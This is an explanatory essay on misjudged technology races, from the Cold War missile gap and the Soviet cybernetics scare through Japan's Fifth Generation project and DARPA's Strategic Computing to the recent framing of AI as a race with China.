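The Office of the Historian has published the September revision, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Analysts had identified Soviet launch sites with certainty for the first time, largely from satellite photographs, and many suspected sites turned out to be empty. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented and kept to an estimate of about 50 launchers. Belfield and Ruhl repeat a claim by Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear adviser at the time, that the 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at exactly four. The declassified text gives 10 to 25, and the space historian Dwayne Day gives four as the count in hindsight in *Of myths and missiles*.

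The analysts had misread Soviet priorities more than Soviet engineering. The first Soviet ICBM worked, but it was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. According to the revised estimate, Soviet leaders chose in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better model. Meanwhile, they installed 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe.

The supposed missile gap helped John F. Kennedy win the very close 1960 presidential election. Despite a persistent myth that officials kept him uninformed, Kennedy had heard the Eisenhower administration's lower estimates and chose to believe the Air Force. Belief in the gap also sped up the American missile programme. Ellsberg recalled that the United States had about 40 ICBMs in 1961, ten times as many as the Soviet Union. Belfield and Ruhl argue that this rapid build-up hastened the present situation, in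 which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

It may not have brought that situation forward by much. The Soviet force grew from 340 launchers to 720 in the year to October 1967, according to official figures quoted by the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). The United States would probably have built hundreds of missiles in the 1960s anyway, unless the Soviet build-up was mostly a reaction to the American one.

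### The cybernetics scare

The mathematician Norbert Wiener introduced cybernetics in 1948 as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures its own results and adjusts, as a thermostat does. Soviet enthusiasts wanted to run the whole economy this way. Regional computer centres, connected by a national network, would collect data from factories, and planners would use the data to correct production. In 1961 the Communist Party put cybernetics into its programme.

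The CIA set up a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics. *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), by the historian Slava Gerovitch, describes how the branch's head, John Ford, was briefing Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the defence secretary's house on 15 October 1962 when news arrived of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Five days later, during the missile crisis, the White House adviser Arthur Schlesinger wrote to Kennedy that an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give the Soviet Union a tremendous advantage. He thought that by 1970 self-teaching computers might be managing whole groups of Soviet industries, and concluded that "we are finished" if America went on neglecting cybernetics.

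The Soviet Union had very few computers. In 1964 the CIA reported that architects were drawing up plans for the Moscow centre of a national economic information system. The institute responsible for developing the system was working in a few rooms without a computer. In 1967 it got its first one, a slow and unreliable machine that it installed in a local high school. Its first network consisted of two computers.

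The network plans were real, but the Soviet government never carried them out. *Why the Soviet Internet Failed* (Peters, 2009) credits the Soviet engineer Anatolii Kitov with apparently the first proposal anywhere for a national civilian computer network, and blames its failure partly on agencies fighting over resources. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) describes how agencies passed the proposals around for debate and revision. Computerised planning threatened the power of the officials who had to approve it. When economists asked the Ministry of Defence to share its own network, it refused, explaining, "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." Soviet scientists and officials kept trying until 1989, as Peters describes in *How Not to Network a Nation*. ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet, had gone online in 1969.

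The American government investigated the Soviet cybernetics threat before spending heavily to counter it. In November 1962 President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, for a panel of experts. One of them, the economist Kenneth Arrow, judged that Soviet economic planners were doing no more than American corporations already did, and that nobody knew how to use the data they had collected. Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964 and found only one modern automated factory, which bottled champagne. CIA analysts kept warning of the threat until at least 1966.

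The scare seems to have had small and contradictory effects. It made the word "cybernetics" sound communist, which hurt American researchers who used it. The Pentagon began funding artificial intelligence generously in 1963, but Baltic Worlds offers no evidence that fear of Soviet cybernetics was the reason. The panel reported that the CIA's account was "a fairy story", although Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who worked with the panel, recalled that calling the threat genuine would have brought AI research all the money it could use for years.

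### Why the alarm outran the evidence

Secrecy made all three errors easier. Groves could not prove that a hidden German factory didn't exist. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and Americans had no good way to check until they could photograph the launch sites. When his son asked at the time why he boasted, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power. The Soviet computer plans were public, but secrecy hid how little had come of them. American secrecy also did damage. The US government kept its information about the true Soviet missile force secret for years and, according to Belfield and Ruhl, sidelined the Army and Navy's doubts.

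Intelligence analysts also deliberately leaned towards the worst plausible case. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* explains that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only waste money on extra insurance. If having one missile too few does nine times as much harm as having one too many, the best plan is to prepare for a number that the rival has only a 10% chance of exceeding. That can be a sensible way to plan, but the number is not a forecast. Until January 1960 the Pentagon gave Congress estimates of what the Soviet Union could build, and many people took them as estimates of what it would build. The insurance argument also leaves out the possibility that a rival may respond to the extra weapons by building more of its own.

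Alarm also helped the people who raised it. The Air Force, which operated America's ICBMs, consistently had the highest estimates of the Soviet force, and Democrats could use those estimates against a Republican administration. The Arms Control Association article cautions that nobody can be sure of their motives, and people can sincerely believe a threat that suits them. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so their lower estimates may also have been self-interested. Simon's panel is a counterexample, because its members had a similar incentive to raise alarm and still reported that the threat was not real.

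Belfield and Ruhl think AI is especially open to such mistakes because software is harder to inspect than missiles. They also cite the AI expert Missy Cummings's warning that a country could fake an advance and lead others to chase something unachievable. These concerns apply mainly to systems that companies or armies keep to themselves. Anyone can test a released model, whereas American analysts in 1959 could not test a Soviet missile.

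### Rivals who were underestimated

American officials have also underestimated a rival. After the Second World War, US intelligence agencies thought 1953 the most probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb. The historian Vince Houghton (2014) recounts in *(W)Archives* that Groves predicted 20 years and President Harry Truman "never". The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton attributes the error to a lack of central direction in the intelligence effort against the Soviet Union, whereas Groves had controlled all atomic intelligence on Germany.

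Sputnik showed that the United States had underestimated the Soviet Union again. Earlier in 1957, American officials had secretly learned that the first Soviet ICBM test came sooner than they had expected. Wohlstetter argues that the inflated forecasts that followed were partly a reaction to this embarrassment. On this account, the missile gap was an overcorrection, and a government that learned from it only to distrust alarming forecasts could underestimate its next rival.

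Wohlstetter collected 51 predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that US defence secretaries made between 1962 and 1971, and compared them with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The midpoint of the predicted range was too high only twice, and the top was too high only nine times. For ICBMs, the midpoint averaged 67% of the true number. These results refute the idea, popular among critics of the arms race, that Americans always exaggerated Soviet strength. The predictions are not 51 independent tests, however, since many concern the same build-up a year or two apart.

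Studies of nuclear proliferation have reached mixed conclusions. Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, found that British and American estimates of other countries' nuclear programmes were right more than 90% of the time. Among the errors since the 1960s, underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2022) examined nearly 200 American assessments of whether countries intended to get nuclear weapons. About 80% of those that could be tested were correct, but the record was very poor in the late 1950s and much better in the 1960s. But Koch's *Weapons grade* reports that the political scientist Alexander Montgomery sees a decades-long pattern of overestimation. The findings seem to depend on the period and on whether researchers look at weapons, technical progress or intentions.

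None of these studies shows how often technology races rest on a misjudged rival. Finding that rate would require listing every race by a fixed rule, including those in which the rival was as strong as feared, and then counting the mistakes. The German bomb, the missile gap and the cybernetics scare are well known because people got them wrong. All three also involve the same country within about 25 years, and the same habits of secrecy and worst-case planning. Bollfrass points out that official inquiries and journalists investigate intelligence failures far more than routine successes, so even a longer list of famous cases would contain too many errors. Belfield and Ruhl claim only that some sprints have been mistaken and that governments should find out what a rival is doing before joining one. How long governments can safely take to find out depends on the threat. Compton could not safely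 have waited for Alsos in 1942, whereas Wiesner had time to go and look for the automated factories.

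## What happened to the national AI programmes of the 1980s?

The Japanese government launched its Fifth Generation project in 1982, with a laboratory, a budget and a staff. Twenty years after the cybernetics scare, Americans were again worried about a foreign computer plan. The United States followed in 1983 with Strategic Computing, which spent about $1 billion over a decade in pursuit of machine intelligence. Both were national efforts to build AI on a timetable, so they are closer precedents for today's AI missions than the Manhattan Project or Apollo. They produced fast computers, but not the intelligent machines their leaders had in mind.

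### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan came to dominate the market for memory chips after a research programme that its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) largely funded and coordinated. MITI then backed the Fifth Generation project, named after the generations of computer design, which engineers usually count from vacuum tubes through transistors to ever denser chips. According to the computer scientist Carl Hewitt, a critic of the project's technical approach, MITI hoped to repeat its success with whole computers and to show that Japan could invent new technology and not just copy American designs (Hewitt (2009), *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems*).

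MITI gave the work to a new research centre in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT). According to ICOT's *Aim of the Project*, the goal was to use logic programming to combine knowledge processing with parallel processing. Knowledge processing meant drawing conclusions from stored facts instead of only retrieving them.

In logic programming, the programmer states facts and rules instead of writing out the steps for the computer to follow, as in an ordinary program. The computer then searches for a proof of whatever the user asks. Suppose the programmer states that Aiko is Ben's parent, that Ben is Chika's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If a user asks for Chika's grandparent, the computer uses the rule to find Chika's parent, Ben, and then Ben's parent, Aiko. European researchers developed Prolog, the best-known logic programming language,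 in the 1970s.

A search like this often splits into independent parts, such as Chika's mother's side and her father's side. A parallel computer, which has many processors working at once, can search both sides together. Robert Kowalski, one of the inventors of logic programming, gave this as a reason for Japan's choice in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation* (online 2009). But when one rule fails, ordinary Prolog goes back and tries another, which is hard to coordinate across hundreds of processors. Designers of parallel versions therefore adopted "committed choice", in which the computer runs the first rule whose conditions hold and ignores the rest, as *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) describes. This made parallel programs practical but gave up some of the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive for AI.

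ICOT's leader, Kazuhiro Fuchi, started with about 40 researchers, all under 35, borrowed from Japanese computer companies for three years at a time. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project later employed around 100 young engineers and cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum, its engineers built five models of a "parallel inference machine", the largest with 512 processors. ICOT announced that the project had achieved its initial goal and ended successfully in March 1993.

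Few people outside ICOT described the project that way. In June 1992 the *New York Times* described it as fizzling out without meeting many of its goals or producing technology that Japanese industry wanted (reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). The government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Hewitt notes in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) that Japanese companies refused to turn ICOT's hardware into products.

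The American computer scientist Evan Tick, who spent a year at ICOT, explained that the machines were hard to sell because ICOT had tried to outperform ordinary microprocessors with special hardware for logic programs, but ordinary microprocessors got faster every year. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, still saw large benefits in the people the project trained. Engineers from rival companies worked together, used email when few Japanese firms did, published abroad and earned an unusual number of doctorates, and several became professors.

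Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, went further and called the project an outstanding success because it had shown that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software. Bibel was a friendly judge who had shared Fuchi's vision since 1979, and he was also addressing a different question. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, similarly argue that the aim was basic research for the world's benefit and never industrial competitiveness. Their account is hard to reconcile with MITI's hope of overtaking the American computer industry, and it describes what the project delivered better than what the ministry originally wanted.

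### How a Japanese project became an American race

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, was a pioneer of expert systems. These programs imitate specialists by applying if-then rules, which programmers collect by interviewing them. In 1983 Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which presented Japan's project as a challenge to the world. *The great race*, a Christian Science Monitor review from that August, reports their prediction that the country that introduced the new machines could become economically and strategically preeminent. They thought the United States was two to three years ahead but wrote that "we are squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day". They considered several responses, including a joint venture with Japan, and strongly preferred a national laboratory.

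Feigenbaum also took the warning to Congress, where he told a House committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing". Roland and Shiman (2002) tell this story in *Strategic Computing*, a history that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, commissioned and then stopped funding. Many computer scientists derided Feigenbaum as Chicken Little. He also had a stake in the outcome. DARPA had long funded his research, and he had co-founded one expert-systems company, Teknowledge, and owned shares in another, IntelliCorp. Both companies later won contracts under the Strategic Computing programme. He may still have been sincere, since he had visited Japan and had spent his career on the technology he was promoting.

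John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name and also worked at Stanford, was much less alarmed. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, written for the magazine *Reason*, McCarthy (1983) predicted that ICOT would succeed in building parallel machines for logic programming, because that was straightforward engineering. He doubted that intelligent processing of knowledge could follow within ten years, because it required fundamental discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on giving computers common sense, his own specialty, he was told "no-one".

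McCarthy also objected to the language of a battle to the death in which only one country's computer industry could survive. He thought an American project modelled on Apollo would be a mistake. Apollo's planners knew from the start what reaching the Moon would require, so they could push everything in the plan and cut everything else. Such cuts would be disastrous if nobody could predict which research would matter. McCarthy preferred to let researchers propose their own goals and compete for money. He pointed out that the integrated circuits of 1983 descended from an approach that the government had declined to support in 1960.

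*Project START* lists Britain's Alvey programme, Europe's ESPRIT and the American consortium Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) as responses to the Japanese challenge. Alvey, which began in 1983, paid companies and universities to work together on chips, software and knowledge-based systems. ESPRIT, which began in 1984, split the cost of joint research between the European Community and firms. MCC was a private venture in Texas, with 21 member companies by 1985 and a research budget of nearly $70 million. Congress reduced the antitrust risk of such ventures in 1984. Nobody yet knew whether the Japanese programme would work, but Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, observed that Western research "quickly reoriented to match the Japanese program".

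In Washington, the argument about Japan worked best on Congress. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, asked for $50 million to start a computing programme, and a senior congressional aide told him to spend substantially more, citing what Japan had done to the American car industry. Cooper and his head of computing, Robert Kahn, had visited Japan and come back thinking that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path. Unlike General Groves, who had refused to rule out a German bomb, Cooper invoked a foreign lead he didn't believe in. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later told Roland and Shiman. He got the money, and President Ronald Reagan signed the budget in December 1983.

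### The plan for Strategic Computing

Kahn, an engineer who had helped to design the forerunner of the internet, thought that several fields of computing were ready to advance together if someone connected them. DARPA drew his plan as a pyramid. Infrastructure, such as networks and research computers, was at the bottom. Microchips came next, then new computer designs, and then AI, which included vision, speech, ordinary language and expert systems. Better chips would make better computers possible, and those computers would run better AI for three military applications, one for each service.

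DARPA planned the Autonomous Land Vehicle for the army. It would drive 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, scout a target and report back. The air force's Pilot's Associate would be a set of expert systems that monitored the aircraft, assessed threats and helped the pilot plan. The navy's battle management system would estimate what enemy ships might do, suggest responses and simulate the results.

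Cooper had insisted on these applications because he thought Congress would not pay for better technology in general. He had run a NASA centre and wanted dates and milestones. Kahn thought nobody could say in advance what the research would make possible. He liked to compare it to the expedition of Lewis and Clark, who could hardly have described the American West before exploring it. While Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had another computer scientist, Lynn Conway, rewrite the plan with more emphasis on applications. The final version contained both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timelines, which Roland and Shiman consider incompatible. In the pyramid, uses would emerge from new technology, while in the timelines the uses came first and the technology had to arrive on schedule.

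Two members of a Pentagon advisory panel raised doubts in 1984, but nobody changed the programme as a result. Robert Everett, a veteran of early military computing, and Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's most important computer, thought AI was less ready than DARPA believed. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ripe. He recommended working on powerful microcomputers, which the market was already improving.

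The most ambitious targets were for expert systems, which draw conclusions by applying, or "firing", rules whose conditions are met. DARPA wanted cooperating systems with 30,000 rules that could fire 12,000 rules a second and work through a minute of events in ten seconds. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and fired 50 to 100 a second.

### Why faster computers did not rescue expert systems

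DARPA more or less got the hardware it wanted. It backed several designs for parallel computers, including the Connection Machine, which linked thousands of simple processors. Engineers reached a trillion operations a second, one of the programme's main hardware goals, partly thanks to later federal programmes.

Speed helps an expert system apply its rules, but somebody still has to write them. The medical program MYCIN, one of the most famous early systems, had taken 20 person-years to produce 475 rules. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. DARPA hoped to avoid this work by funding a "generic" expert system, which contained the reasoning machinery but no specialist knowledge. Users would load knowledge of tank warfare or ship repairs as needed, and the program would help collect it.

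DARPA gave this job to the two young companies connected with Feigenbaum. IntelliCorp, which had begun by selling software to geneticists, promised in 1984 to build a tool that could acquire knowledge, plan, consider hypothetical situations and explain its conclusions. Researchers had worked on each of these abilities separately, but nobody had combined them in one program. IntelliCorp made progress on some of the parts but could not get them to work together. Teknowledge tried to build a system that would connect many kinds of software, but the result was late and deficient. Both companies went back to writing custom systems for individual clients.

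A deeper difficulty was that new rules could conflict with existing ones. If any two rules might interact, 2,000 rules give about 2 million pairs and 30,000 give about 450 million, not counting interactions among three or more rules. Programmers struggled to predict what a large system would do or to work out why it had gone wrong. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the Teknowledge project, wrote in 1992 that the field still lacked a theory of how to organise knowledge so that such systems could grow and still be understood.

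Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought that expert systems worked when clever programmers tailored them to a narrow subject, and that nobody had found general principles behind the successes. If so, there was no basis for building a generic version. He made researchers defend their projects in 15 minutes or less and told both companies that their funding would end. Feigenbaum himself later conceded that the first generation of expert systems had been narrow, brittle and isolated.

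The Autonomous Land Vehicle had a similar problem with the physical world. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book by the writer Gwern Branwen, quotes their account of its tests in Colorado. The vehicle could usually distinguish the road from the dirt beside it, until heavy vehicles tracked dirt onto the road. In autumn, the lower sun glittered on pebbles in the tarmac and confused the vehicle. One contractor's program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the company couldn't test it in a parking lot. Engineers could fix each fault as it appeared, but new faults appeared outdoors faster than they could write instructions to handle them.

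By the late 1980s the optimism had gone. Investors had expected products sooner than companies like Teknowledge could deliver them, and the market for specialised AI computers collapsed as ordinary workstations overtook them. People in the field call such periods of lost confidence and funding "AI winters". DARPA cancelled the land vehicle and the Pilot's Associate. It never formally ended Strategic Computing but moved its attention to "high performance computing", very fast machines for scientific calculation. Congress's auditors noticed the change in 1993, but Congress didn't ask for an explanation.

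### What lasted

Some of the most useful results came from the least glamorous part of the pyramid. MOSIS, a service Kahn approved in 1979, let students and researchers send in chip designs electronically. It combined many designs in one production run to share the cost, and returned working chips within about two months for a few hundred dollars. Strategic Computing extended the service, which made chips for 1,880 projects in 1989, its busiest year. Several designers of parallel computers used it to test their ideas.

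Parallel computing was probably the programme's clearest technical success. Earlier designers had struggled to make many processors share work and memory, but by the early 1990s DARPA's contractors had shown that thousands of processors could work together on real problems. The general approach survived, although the machines were difficult to program and the maker of the Connection Machine failed as a hardware company.

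Speech recognition also met its targets. DARPA wanted a system that could recognise 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker, with moderate background noise, and researchers had such systems running by the end of the programme. They relied mainly on statistics, so they didn't have to write a rule for every case. Programs used recordings to estimate how likely each sound was to produce a given pattern of frequencies. They also learned which words tend to follow each other, so that after "turn" they would choose "right" over "write". This part of the AI programme most resembled today's methods, and it did much better than the parts that depended on handwritten knowledge.

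Expert systems found a more modest place. The navy got two that helped with planning and analysis. DART, a logistics planner, helped the US military move forces for the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART justified everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. A DARPA director said that it repaid 30 years of the agency's AI investment within months. These claims come from people with an interest in the programme, and *ARPA and SCI* remarks that they may reflect the cost of war, or how little DARPA had spent on AI, as much as the software. In Japan, companies adopted expert systems as everyday tools, independently of ICOT's special machines. A 1994 Stanford University News Service release describes one firm that estimated it was saving about $8 million a year.

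The work on autonomous vehicles took longest to produce useful results. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University kept developing their own test vehicles after DARPA cancelled the army's. Gwern traces Waymo's driverless taxis back to these vehicles through the DARPA Grand Challenge, a series of robot-car races in the 2000s. DARPA had promised a vehicle by 1993, but the technology came into use decades later, in taxis rather than in the army.

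### A wrong bet, bad timing or bad management?

Both governments made some wrong technical choices. Japan committed itself to special machines for logic programs, and DARPA put expert systems near the top of its pyramid. One test of whether a method was wrong or only premature is whether it succeeded once computers improved. Computers are now far faster than anything DARPA planned, yet nobody has revived the 30,000-rule generic expert system as a route to machine intelligence. ICOT's special hardware did no better, because ordinary chips kept catching up with it.

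The goals for vision and driving were sound but set too early. Cars can now drive themselves using neural networks. Researchers knew about neural networks in the 1980s, but according to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the method, computers were then thousands of times too slow and datasets thousands of times too small. Some technical details of the networks were also wrong. So DARPA probably could not have reached machine intelligence by 1993 even if it had bet on neural networks. The explanation that a project came too early is more convincing when somebody later reaches the same goal and can name what was missing, though it is an easy excuse for any failure.

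The programme was poorly managed. DARPA had seven directors between 1983 and 1993, including one acting director, and its computing office changed leaders almost as often. Kahn and Conway spent much of 1984 fighting for control. Later budget cuts fell heavily on the programme. Roland and Shiman conclude that it "failed for want of connection", because the parts of the pyramid never came together as planned. But an application manager who needed a vision system in 1988 could not have designed around one, because nobody had invented it yet.

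Japan's Fifth Generation project fell short even though Fuchi led it throughout and kept to its original direction. The *New York Times* suggested that this persistence had become a liability, because the computer industry had moved in a different direction by 1992. Two cases are too few to be sure, but DARPA's effort might well have failed under steadier leadership too, only in a more orderly way. The instability may even have helped a little, since a new office head was willing to stop paying for generic expert systems after a few years.

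Bad timing therefore seems the best explanation for why neither country got intelligent machines, while the wrong bets explain why so much work on logic hardware and generic expert systems led nowhere. More money would probably not have changed either outcome. DARPA's annual AI spending roughly tripled, from $14 million to $44 million, and one observer worried that the field had more money than scientists.

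### What carries over to AI today

Expert systems did not improve much with faster computers, whereas neural networks do, as the scaling laws describe. Kahn had no comparable evidence that expert systems would still work with 15 times as many rules. *ARPA and SCI* treats this difference in scaling as the main difference between the two periods. It makes the 1980s a weak basis for predicting another AI winter, though people sometimes cite them for that purpose.

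That doesn't make every current goal reachable. McCarthy's objection still applies to anything that needs a discovery, such as a new method of learning or a reliable way to control very capable systems. The old programmes also suggest that it matters which targets a mission meets. DARPA and ICOT could both report faster machines year after year while making little progress towards the intelligent behaviour those machines were supposed to produce. A government that measures its AI mission by chips installed or data centres built could also mistake more hardware for progress towards its goals.

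The 1980s offer almost no evidence about what a country gains by winning an AI race, because no country reached the goal. The American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade, but little of that was due to Strategic Computing, because Japan had chosen a poor approach before the United States responded. The programmes were also small by current standards. Strategic Computing's $1 billion, spread over a decade, would pay for only a few of today's leading models. Governments funded most basic AI research then, but companies fund most of it now, so a government that commits to one design for ten years is even more likely than MITI was to be overtaken by commercial products.

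## How did AI come to be described as a race with China?

In the 1980s, Washington worried about Japan's national computer plan. Since 2017 it has worried about China's, and this worry has lasted much longer. Three consecutive American administrations have treated AI as a contest with China, though officials and companies have used that contest to defend policies that contradict each other.

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

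In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Go is an ancient Chinese board game with too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in China. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google's Chinese business, later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment".

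Two months after Ke Jie's defeat, China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan's goals were for China to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also described AI as a new focus of international competition, so the language of rivalry came from China as well as the United States.

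The idea of an AI race with China caught on quickly in the United States. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, told a Washington conference that America would lead for about five more years before China caught up "extremely quickly", according to *Eric Schmidt says America needs to ‘get its act together’* (2017). He expected China to use AI for both commercial and military purposes. Transformer describes a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* from the same year, in which the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS called the contest at least as consequential as the space race.

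In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, warned Congress that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. Senators had called him to testify after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), his prepared notes also included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, in case anyone proposed it.

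Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that summer, and Schmidt became its chairman. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces the phrase "AI cold war" to a *Wired* article published that October. The paper distinguishes the phrase from "AI race" because "cold war" presents the other country as a military threat, which governments can use to justify exceptional measures.

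### How often did the press describe AI as a race?

Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding wrote in 2018 that a Google search for "AI arms race" returned more than 50,000 results, compared with fewer than 300 before 2016. But people were also writing more about AI in general in those years. Researchers have to count mentions of a race as a share of all writing about AI to find out whether the race was taking up more of the discussion.

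*Mainframes*, a 2020 CSET study, looked for descriptions of AI as a race between governments or companies in more than 4,000 articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*. It counted phrases such as "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent" as examples of this frame. The number of articles using the frame grew, but their share of AI coverage peaked in 2015, two years before China published its AI plan.

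The researchers also recorded why each writer or speaker used the frame. Most were explaining the state of the world, though a growing share wanted to change policy or criticise the frame itself. In the United States, those who used it to call for change were most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Abroad, they were most often from the French and Russian governments. China's absence from that list doesn't mean much, because the articles were all in English.

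CSET's larger study, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), compared four ways of framing AI across 125,567 articles that mentioned it in 325 American news sources. The competition frame appeared 1,702 times, or in about 1.4% of the articles, and in 2020 the share was 1.3%. More than 95% of the articles used none of the four frames, and many simply reported company finances.

The true share could be higher. The search looked for words such as "rivalry" or "arms race" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so it would probably have missed a sentence like "America must stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence". On the other hand, many of the 1,702 cases had nothing to do with China. The largest source, with 380 cases, was PR Newswire, which distributes company press releases. The counts also end in 2020, before most of the events that made the race with China central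 to American policy.

### The National Security Commission and the chip controls

Schmidt's fellow commissioners included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In their final report, published in March 2021, they wrote that the United States had to win the AI competition with China. They asked Congress to double civilian spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and wanted the Pentagon to increase its AI spending fivefold. They also recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking machines to keep American chip technology at least two generations ahead of China's.

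The government did only part of this. The Pentagon's request for AI money more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided about $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research in the United States. The commission had more influence on export controls, partly through its people. Transformer cites a *WIRED* report that traced the controls to several officials who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Jason Matheny, who had also worked at the commission.

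In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. He was speaking at an event run by the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

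Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. The 2022 rule covered chips that were very fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips, which matters when thousands of them train one model together. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, soon offered China a version with slower connections that fell just outside the rule. Officials rewrote the rule in October 2023 to cover it. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats the 2022 controls as a decisive shift because they directly targeted the computing power behind leading AI systems. It finds that the controls raised the cost and uncertainty of AI development in China.

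American officials gave security reasons for the controls, saying that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens. These reasons don't depend on a race to AGI. If a chip can help simulate a nuclear explosion, a government has a reason to block its sale to a military rival, whoever is ahead in AI. In the literature, He and Heeks find other security arguments, such as the difficulty of keeping digital technology inside any country's borders and the Chinese military's interest in what it calls "intelligentized warfare".

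The controls reduced American chip firms' sales, which is also evidence against the idea that companies invented the race to make money. Nvidia had warned investors in August 2022 that an earlier restriction could cost it $400 million in one quarter.

### AGI enters the argument

OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after the controls, and people in Washington began to talk about a race to AGI as well as competition over weapons and industry. Axios reported in January 2025 that senior Biden officials brought up China in every background conversation and judged every move by whether it would keep China from winning. Sullivan is a partial exception, since by 2026 he was arguing that the right policy depended on whether China was racing at all.

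At the same time, companies invoked the race with China in the debate over regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) found that industry witnesses at the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight often connected lightly regulated AI with American values, and that several senators then repeated the connection. Rijul Gupta, chief executive of DeepMedia AI, warned the senators against copying China's rules. By technology investor Marc Andreessen's account in Responsible Statecraft, policymakers he met privately favoured regulation at first but changed their tone when he mentioned China.

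The most explicit call for a race to AGI came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. The leading recommendation of its annual report, published on 19 November 2024, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human abilities in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

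The proposal was less like the Manhattan Project than its name suggested, because companies, rather than a secret federal laboratory, would have done most of the work and received much of the money. The commissioners wanted Congress to allow long-term government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI its highest priority rating for scarce supplies. The recommendation had no legal force, but it described AI as both a race and a national mission in an official document with support from both parties.

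It also assumed a rival with the same goal. The journalist Garrison Lovely responded with an article titled "China hawks are manufacturing an AI arms race". Schmidt, however, thought the danger had grown. The day before the commission published its report, he told a Harvard audience that the United States was falling behind China, a change from his earlier view (The Harvard Crimson, 2024).

### DeepSeek R1 and the AI Action Plan

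DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. R1 was open-weight and performed nearly as well as the best American models on many tests. DeepSeek had reported spending only about $5.6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on. That figure excluded earlier research and staff costs, but investors were still alarmed, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January.

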